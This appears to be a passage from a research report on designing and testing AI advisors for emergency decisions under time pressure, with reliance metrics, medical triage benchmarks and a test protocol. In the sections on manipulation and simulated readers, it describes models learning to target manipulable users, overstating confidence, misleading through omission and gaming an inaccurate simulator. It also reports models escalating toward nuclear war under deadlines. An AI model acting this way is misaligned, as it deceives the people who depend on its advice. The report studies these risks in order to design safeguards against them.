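| Bhatt and colleagues | The case and this person's earlier results with each kind of help | A correct answer, less the cost of the help | Gains for people who need different help with different topics |
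| Buçinca and colleagues | Records of earlier users, including their knowledge of the task | Accuracy or, in a separate version, learning | Significantly better accuracy, but learning improved only sometimes |

In Noti and Chen's study, participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Holding back advice that was unlikely to help made participants more responsive to the advice they did get. The same restraint in an emergency advisor could reduce alarm fatigue.

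Modiste learns what kind of help to give someone while they use it. It tries different kinds, such as a model's prediction or the consensus of experts, and gradually favours whichever leads that person to the right answer. This requires many decisions with quick feedback, and each trial risks giving the person the wrong kind of help. An organisation could train an advisor this way in drills but shouldn't experiment on a trauma surgeon during an operation.

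Buçinca and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from past records instead of live experiments. They tested it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. People made more accurate decisions with the help it chose than with any other type of support tested. The results for people's learning were mixed, which matters because an advisor that maximises accuracy today may do little to preserve the skills people need when it fails.

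None of these three methods was designed for decisions made in seconds. To adapt them, developers would need to add the remaining time to the inputs and reduce the reward by the loss that delay causes. They would also need data from people in a hurry, because people respond to advice differently when they are rushed.

### Advice that people only partly follow

The best action may not be the best thing to recommend if the person is likely to follow only part of the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse this problem in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). Their method chooses the recommendations with the best expected result, given a model of the decision, the person's usual behaviour and the probability that they follow each recommendation. They prove that ignoring partial compliance can leave people far worse off than no advice would, while allowing for it guarantees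 a result at least as good as having no advice.

Suppose an engineer has a failing database. The best plan is to disconnect it and then start the backup, which earns 100 points. If the engineer does only the first step, customers lose all service and the result is −300. Turning away new orders earns 40 points and takes one step. If the engineer follows each instruction with probability θ, and does nothing more after ignoring one, the expected values are:

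two-step plan = 100θ² − 300θ(1 − θ)

one-step plan = 40θ

The two-step plan is much better with perfect compliance, but at 80 percent compliance it earns 16 points, compared with 32 for turning away orders. It is the better recommendation only when the compliance rate, θ, is above 85 percent.

An advisor should recommend the simpler action here, but telling the engineer that it is the best possible plan would be dishonest. Designers may also be able to improve the plan itself by having the backup start before the engineer disconnects the old database, which would make an interruption between the two steps much less dangerous.

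### Whose priorities

All these methods need a way to score decisions. Scoring is hard when experienced people disagree about the right choice, as they may when two patients need the only available surgeon. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the In the Moment programme in 2022 to study this problem, starting with battlefield triage.

The programme aims to produce algorithms that people would trust to make decisions, not just advise on them. Researchers identify attributes that explain why trusted medics make different choices, then tune an algorithm to match a particular medic's profile. People then judge records of decisions without knowing which came from an algorithm, and say whether they would delegate to the decision-maker.

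In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu and colleagues wrote 62 medical triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and risk aversion. They could steer language models towards a chosen attribute with instructions rather than retraining, though this worked better for some models than others.

An advisor could use a similar profile to decide which facts to mention first or which of two defensible actions to recommend. People might be more willing to use an advisor that shares their priorities, but that doesn't show its advice is good. An advisor that copies a medic's priorities may also repeat the medic's mistakes, and the patients might have chosen different priorities. A hospital should therefore settle these priorities openly before an emergency.

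### A combined objective

We can combine these ideas into a single objective, which is a synthesis and not a tested recipe. The advisor should choose the message m that leads to the best expected decision by a hurried reader, allowing for the time the message takes:

V(m) = Σ p(H | E) × p(A | m, H) × u(A, H, t + d(m))

The sum covers every possible cause H and every action A the reader might take. As in Horvitz and Barry's method, p(H | E) is the probability of a cause given the advisor's evidence, and u is the value of an action at the time the reader takes it. The delay d(m) includes the time to write message m, read it and choose an action. The middle term, p(A | m, H), is the probability that this reader takes action A after receiving the message.

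That probability depends on the true cause because the reader may see or smell something the advisor can't. Horvitz and Barry's formulas left out such knowledge. In a simulator, developers know the true cause and can give the reader clues that the advisor doesn't get. The advisor would then learn when a short description, which leaves the reader free to use those clues, works better than a command.

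Training could repeat five steps:

1. The simulator chooses a hidden cause and a time budget.
2. The advisor receives the sensor readings and the remaining time, then writes several alternative messages.
3. For each message, a simulated reader sees as much as a person could read in the time, along with any private clues, and acts.
4. The simulator scores the action at the moment the reader takes it.
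5. Training makes the messages that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

In the earlier table, the average score under time pressure is about 53 points. Training would favour "Stop the feed: 142 degrees and rising", which scores about 23 points above the average, and discourage the long explanation, which scores about 30 below. Silence is scored in the same way as the messages, so the advisor can learn to say nothing when a message would only cause delay.

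### When the simulated reader is wrong

Band and colleagues justify their artificial reader by saying that reading "is *not a fundamentally hard task*". That is reasonable for an unhurried reader, but people in an emergency skip words, anchor on the first thing they see and sometimes don't look at the screen. An advisor trained on a reader that never does these things may write messages that work only in training.

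Developers can make the simulated reader more realistic by cutting off the message when time runs out. At four words a second, a reader with three seconds sees only the first 12 words, so the advisor learns to put the action first. Developers should base the reader's other habits, such as how often it follows poor advice, on experiments with people under time pressure.

Small errors in the simulated reader can still change which message is better. In the table, adding "142 degrees and rising" makes the operator 5 percentage points more likely to act correctly. If the true gain were only 2 points, the bare command would be better. Developers therefore need to test the messages on real people throughout training and correct the simulated reader where its behaviour differs. The penalty for moving away from the original way of writing limits how far an advisor can exploit an inaccurate simulated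 reader, but developers can't learn from it how real readers behave.

### When the reward encourages manipulation

An advisor rewarded when people follow its recommendations would learn to persuade them even when it was wrong. Organisations may be tempted to reward this compliance because they can easily record it, whereas they may not know for weeks whether a recommendation was right. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others normally. A test that measured only average behaviour could miss this.

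Rewarding good decisions is safer but can still encourage the advisor to overstate its confidence. Suppose the advisor is 80 percent sure that the operator should stop the feed. Claiming 95 percent would make the operator 10 percentage points more likely to take the right action, adding about 9.4 points to the value of the message. Developers could add a penalty like the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but the overstatement would increase it by an average of only (0.95 − 0.80)², or 0.0225. They would have to multiply the penalty by more than 400 to cancel the gain.

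Even then, a smaller exaggeration would increase the model's reward. If the gain from persuasion rises steadily with the stated confidence, a multiplier that makes a claim of 95 percent just break even would still reward the model more for claiming 87.5 percent than for reporting its true confidence. This is because the squared penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the claim gets closer to the truth.

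It would be safer to have a separate part of the system, trained only to be accurate, calculate the confidence figure. The part that writes the message could leave the figure out but couldn't change it. The advisor could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, so developers would also need to check what it omits.

### When there are too few real crises

An advisor used during outages may see few serious ones. Suppose developers want to know whether a new style of message raises the share of correct decisions from 80 to 85 percent. They would need about 900 decisions with each style to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company with 40 major outages a year, and one important decision in each, would take 45 years to collect those 1,800 decisions.

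A large set of past records is less useful than it seems, because each record shows only what happened after the message someone sent. If the advisor always told engineers to reverse an update, the records can't show what the engineers would have done if it had told them only that errors began two minutes after the update. Offline reinforcement learning can't recover that information without assumptions.

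Most of the training would therefore have to come from simulations, drills and minor incidents. These have their own biases, since simulator designers include only the failures they can imagine. If a high temperature always means a failed pump in the simulator, the advisor will learn to recommend an action for that temperature without checking the sensor. Developers can vary the causes, give the advisor false readings and keep some kinds of failure out of training to test how it handles new ones. In an emergency unlike any it has trained on, the advisor should say that it doesn't recognise the situation and, if possible, suggest a holding action.

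### When the advisor misjudges the urgency

The objective also depends on knowing how much time is left, which the wording of a request may not show. Someone who types "I need this now" may have until tomorrow, while a paramedic with seconds to act may ask a calm, ordinary question. The advisor should therefore get the remaining time from a sensor or a clock whenever possible.

When the advisor has to guess whether someone is in a hurry, one mistake is worse than the other. In the table, giving the short message with a reason to someone who has plenty of time loses 10 points compared with the full explanation, while giving the full explanation to someone in a hurry loses about 53. The short message is therefore better whenever there is more than about a 16 percent chance that the person is in a hurry.

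The advisor can often avoid choosing between a brief answer and a full one by giving the action and one reason first, then the explanation. An operator in a hurry can stop reading after the first line. In speech, the advisor should pause after the first sentence, because further explanation could drown out a colleague or an alarm.

When a person seems to be in a hurry, an advisor should be more willing to shorten its answer than to change the content. If it dropped its checks whenever someone claimed to be in a hurry, a fraudster could make that claim to get a payment approved.

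## How to test an advisor

The simplest way to test an advisor is to measure how often people decide correctly with its help. But this rate can stay almost the same while people become much worse at catching the advisor's mistakes. A test that measures only this rate can therefore miss a weakness that is most harmful in an unfamiliar emergency.

### Why overall accuracy hides the danger

Suppose an advisor is right 85 percent of the time. Calm users follow 95 percent of its right advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice. Hurried users follow 98 percent of its right advice and 85 percent of its wrong advice. Suppose also that a user who rejects right advice makes a mistake, and one who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. Calm users then decide correctly in 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 86.75 percent of cases, and hurried users in 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 85.55 percent.

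| Advice is right | Calm users correct | Hurried users correct |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (ordinary emergencies) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 50% (a novel crisis) | 67.5% | 56.5% |

In ordinary emergencies, hurried users catch 15 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 40 percent for calm users. Their accuracy is only 1.2 points lower because wrong advice is rare and they also reject less of the right advice. In the novel crisis, the same habits put them 11 points behind. If the advisor were right more than about 89 percent of the time, hurried users would score higher than calm ones, and a tester who looked only at the average might conclude that haste helped them.

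The assumption about rejected advice fits a choice between two actions. If there are more than two, some people who reject wrong advice will pick another wrong action. Both groups would then do worse, and the gap in the novel crisis would shrink.

A difference in the average also takes far more data to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 1.2-point difference, a tester would need about 13,000 decisions from each group. Detecting the increase from 60 to 85 percent in how often people follow wrong advice takes only about 50 wrong-advice decisions from each.

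### What to measure

Testers should report accuracy at several time limits, because an advisor that helps people who have two minutes may hinder people who have ten seconds. They should also count late decisions as errors if the default outcome is bad. If people decide in time in 80 percent of cases and are right in 90 percent of those, their accuracy is then 72 percent. Leaving out the late cases would raise it to 90 percent and favour advice that takes a long time to read.

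The next step is to measure separately how people use right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, which Haduong and Smith used in their hotel review experiment. Both require people to answer once before they see the advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

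relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

A change to the advisor can make people better at accepting corrections they need but worse at keeping their own right answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples accepted more of the corrections they needed than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case, but they were worse at keeping their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide this kind of problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of good reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent).

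Swaroop and colleagues found that asking hurried people for their own answer before they see the advice can make them follow bad advice less often. A test that does this may therefore make an advisor look safer than it will be in a control room where nobody asks for a first answer. If the advisor will give its advice first in real use, it should do so in the test. The tester can then report how often people follow right and wrong advice, and use a separate group without an advisor to estimate what they would have done alone.

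That group also provides the unaided baseline, which has to come from equally skilled people with the same time limit. If operators working alone would be right 65 percent of the time in the novel crisis, the hurried users in the example would do better without the advisor. With it, they are right 56.5 percent of the time, although that is still better than the advisor's own 50 percent.

### Do people and AI do better together?

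*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means people working with AI did better than the comparison.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, uses AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all of which involved generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers.

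| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

All four differences are statistically significant. AI usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone.

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. People judging hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time and the AI again 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who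 are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Time pressure may make more tasks resemble the hotel review task, since it usually lowers people's unaided accuracy, while a fast model can be as accurate as before. This is a guess, because neither analysis discusses time pressure. Falling short of the AI's average isn't a reason to remove the person. In the opening example, calm users barely improve on the advisor in ordinary emergencies (86.8 percent against 85) but greatly outperform it in the novel crisis (67.5 percent against 50).

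Most experiments can't answer the question for their own task because they don't measure how the AI performs alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis come from experiments that did. The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with having the advisor monitor the clock or the coolant flow while the operator chooses the action. However, Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't establish cause.

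### Flaws in common experiments

Participants in these experiments often make dozens of similar decisions in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether this routine makes people careless. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose the profession of the person described in each, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance through the series.

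In three of the four groups, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. This suggests that long experiments may overstate how much people would over-rely on an advisor in a real emergency that comes once a month.

The second half of the experiment made this less certain, because spreading the blocks over separate sessions at least an hour apart for some participants did not clearly reduce over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ten sessions annoyed people as much as one long one. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, in which case over-reliance would build up at work too. A tester can at least report each person's response to their first piece of wrong advice separately from their responses to later ones.

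A tester also has to include more errors than the real advisor makes, but not so many that people stop listening to the advice. Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment had too few errors to measure over-reliance well. Haduong and Smith's AI was wrong half the time, which gave plenty of data, but nobody would install an advisor that unreliable.

Time limits can be unrealistic too. If nothing happens when the limit passes, people can ignore it. If the limit is generous, the experiment may find no effect of haste because nobody had to hurry. Participants are often online volunteers with no experience of the task. In the 2026 analysis, volunteers recruited from online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, so their results may not apply to trained staff.

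### Testing the model without people

Developers can test a model's answers much faster without having people use them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent medical test of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and a language model grades each answer against those criteria.

One part of HealthBench tests whether a model recognises emergencies. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 453 conversations in this part on which most physicians agreed: 139 emergencies, 134 that were not, and 180 that depended on facts the user hadn't given. In a chat, a good answer to the last kind can ask for those facts, but asking may not make sense with 20 seconds left. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) allows for this by telling graders not to penalise a model for skipping questions when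 someone has clear emergency symptoms.

*InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional, the successor for clinicians, has 525 cases and adjusts scores for answer length. That discourages padding, but the test is not timed. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. Neither score indicates how well a physician or a model would do in a trauma room.

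An advisor can also score well and still make a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to give a drug, and graded both versions. Under HealthBench's criteria, the original answer scored higher than the faulty one about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50 percent. HealthBench Professional's criteria did little better than chance. Criteria can catch only the errors their writers thought to check for. The writers had often checked for advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care, but usually not for wrong doses.

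The direction of a model's mistakes matters as much as their number. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, gave 12 models cases in which it was clear how soon the patient needed care. Each model answered once by choosing one of four levels of urgency and once in ordinary conversation, from which another model worked out the level. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy both ways:

| Form of answer | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
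|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of four levels | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Conversation | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |

In conversation, GPT-5.4 understated the urgency about twice as often. A needless trip to hospital wastes an evening, but a delay in treating a heart attack can kill, so the set of answers that understates urgency more often is much worse.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. When physicians had judged that a patient should go to an emergency department at once, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 51.6 percent of its responses.

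That percentage comes from four cases covering two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency. It had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. An advisor for a reactor could fail in the same way if it looked at the current temperature and ignored the trend.

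Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one version of each case through six other models. The original test made the model pick a letter and forbade it to ask questions. Under those rules, the six models understated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17 percent of responses. They understated it in 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and in 21 percent when the researchers kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter.

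The free-text answers were better than the 50 percent figure suggests. Typically, a model told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test came back high or they couldn't get one. The graders had to fit this into one of four levels and chose "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked two of these answers considered them safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't say how much of its failure came from the format.

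Tests of an emergency advisor should use its advice in the exact form that people will see. "Go now if the reading is high" is useless to someone who has no meter and no time to take a reading, even if it is sensible advice for someone with a meter and ten minutes. If the advisor may ask questions in real use, the test should supply the answers and count the time they take against the advisor.

Newer models still make these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7 percent of all responses and 8 percent of the high-risk ones. Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3 percent of all responses and 22 percent of the high-risk ones. These figures are rough because there were only 50 high-risk responses per model, but both models erred more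 often where a mistake would do the most harm.

### When people use the model

A model can pass all these tests and still not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

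| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group and were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or slightly more, but many users didn't include it in their final answer.

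An advisor connected to a plant's sensors depends less on what the user types, so the first problem may be smaller. The second could easily be worse when the user is in a hurry. The participants had no time limit, and Bean and colleagues note that their scenarios left out the urgency and stress of a real illness. The chatbots also date from 2024, and better ones might lose less in the exchange with users.

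The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3 percent of the time, much more often than the real people did. They also varied too little, since in 26 of 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, and didn't predict this at all for the task of naming medical conditions.

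Developers who train an advisor on a simulated reader still need to test it on real people. Simulations are an easy way to find obvious failures, such as a message that nobody could finish reading in time.

### Whether a deadline changes the advice

Time pressure can also change what the model itself chooses. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At each turn, a model chose an action ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these actions on a scale that reached 1,000, with tactical nuclear use at 450. Twelve of the crises had a deadline.

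GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its median peak was 175, which means threats and military alerts, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median of about 850 in both. A tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have considered GPT-5.2 the more cautious of the two.

The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the games with deadlines also differed in other ways. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the deadline is the most likely explanation, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. There were few games, and the models were choosing actions to win, not advising someone. Still, it would be reckless to assume that advice tested without a deadline will stay the same under one.

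A tester can easily check how time pressure affects an advisor by giving it the same case several times and changing only the time left. Some changes in the answer are right, such as switching from a diagnosis to a holding action when the diagnosis would come too late. But if the advisor recommends a more drastic action only because there is less time, its designers need to find out why before anyone uses it.

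### A protocol

A test of the chemical plant advisor can serve as a complete example. The numbers below are a proposal, and other workplaces would need different ones.

The participants should be qualified operators who have practised with the advisor in a simulator, seen how each emergency turned out and learned roughly how often the advisor is wrong. The tester randomly assigns them to six groups. One group has no advisor, and each of the others gets one form of advice: a recommendation, a list of options, status information, a statement of uncertainty or a holding action.

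The tester should base the time limits on how long the task takes. If unaided operators need about 30 seconds to read the instruments and decide, limits of 20 and 60 seconds give time-pressure ratios of 1.5 and 0.5. When the time runs out, the relief valve opens in the simulator, and the tester records the result. The tester should use the two limits on different days so that the habit of hurrying doesn't carry over.

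Each operator handles 12 emergencies at each limit:

| Kind of emergency | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 2 |

The advisor is therefore right in 88 percent of the familiar emergencies and half of the unfamiliar ones, close to the figures in the opening example. An unfamiliar emergency is a kind of failure that is in neither the operators' practice nor the advisor's training data. The operators should face the 24 emergencies a few at a time during long stretches of routine monitoring, rather than one after another as in an exam.

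The planted errors should resemble the advisor's real ones. A faulty sensor works well because it can make any form of advice wrong, producing a false temperature, a needless order to quench, or a list that omits the right action. The tester should prepare right and wrong advice for each emergency and vary which one an operator gets. Otherwise the wrong advice might fall on the hardest cases. The tester should tell operators beforehand that the simulator may contain errors, and tell them afterwards which ones they saw.

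The sample size depends on the smallest difference the tester needs to detect. Suppose operators with 20 seconds follow 60 percent of wrong recommendations, and the plant would switch to another form of advice if it cut that to 45 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the tester needs about 170 wrong-advice decisions in each group if they are all independent. But each operator makes three of these decisions, and one person's decisions tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4, to about 240. That requires 80 operators in each of the six groups, or 480 in all, and more if the tester wants to compare every form with every other.

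Few companies have 480 operators available. Several plants could share the test, or engineering students could try all the forms first. Operators would then compare the two most promising forms with no advisor, which takes 240 people. Students may need more direct advice than veterans, so their results should be used only to rule out forms that clearly fail, such as a list nobody can read in 20 seconds.

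The planted errors are more frequent than real ones, so the raw average will understate how well people would do in ordinary service. The tester can correct for this by putting the measured rates for right and wrong advice and the advisor's real reliability into the accuracy formula. But those rates may change when errors are rarer and people become less watchful. The best guide to that change is probably how each operator responds to the first wrong advice after a run of right advice.

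The plant should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests that good scores elsewhere can't cancel a critical safety error in a medical answer. The plant could likewise reject any form of advice if hurried operators who receive it let the valve open more often in unfamiliar emergencies than operators with no advisor, even if it works well in familiar ones. The plant should also repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer updates the model, since the new version may make mistakes that operators haven't learned to catch.
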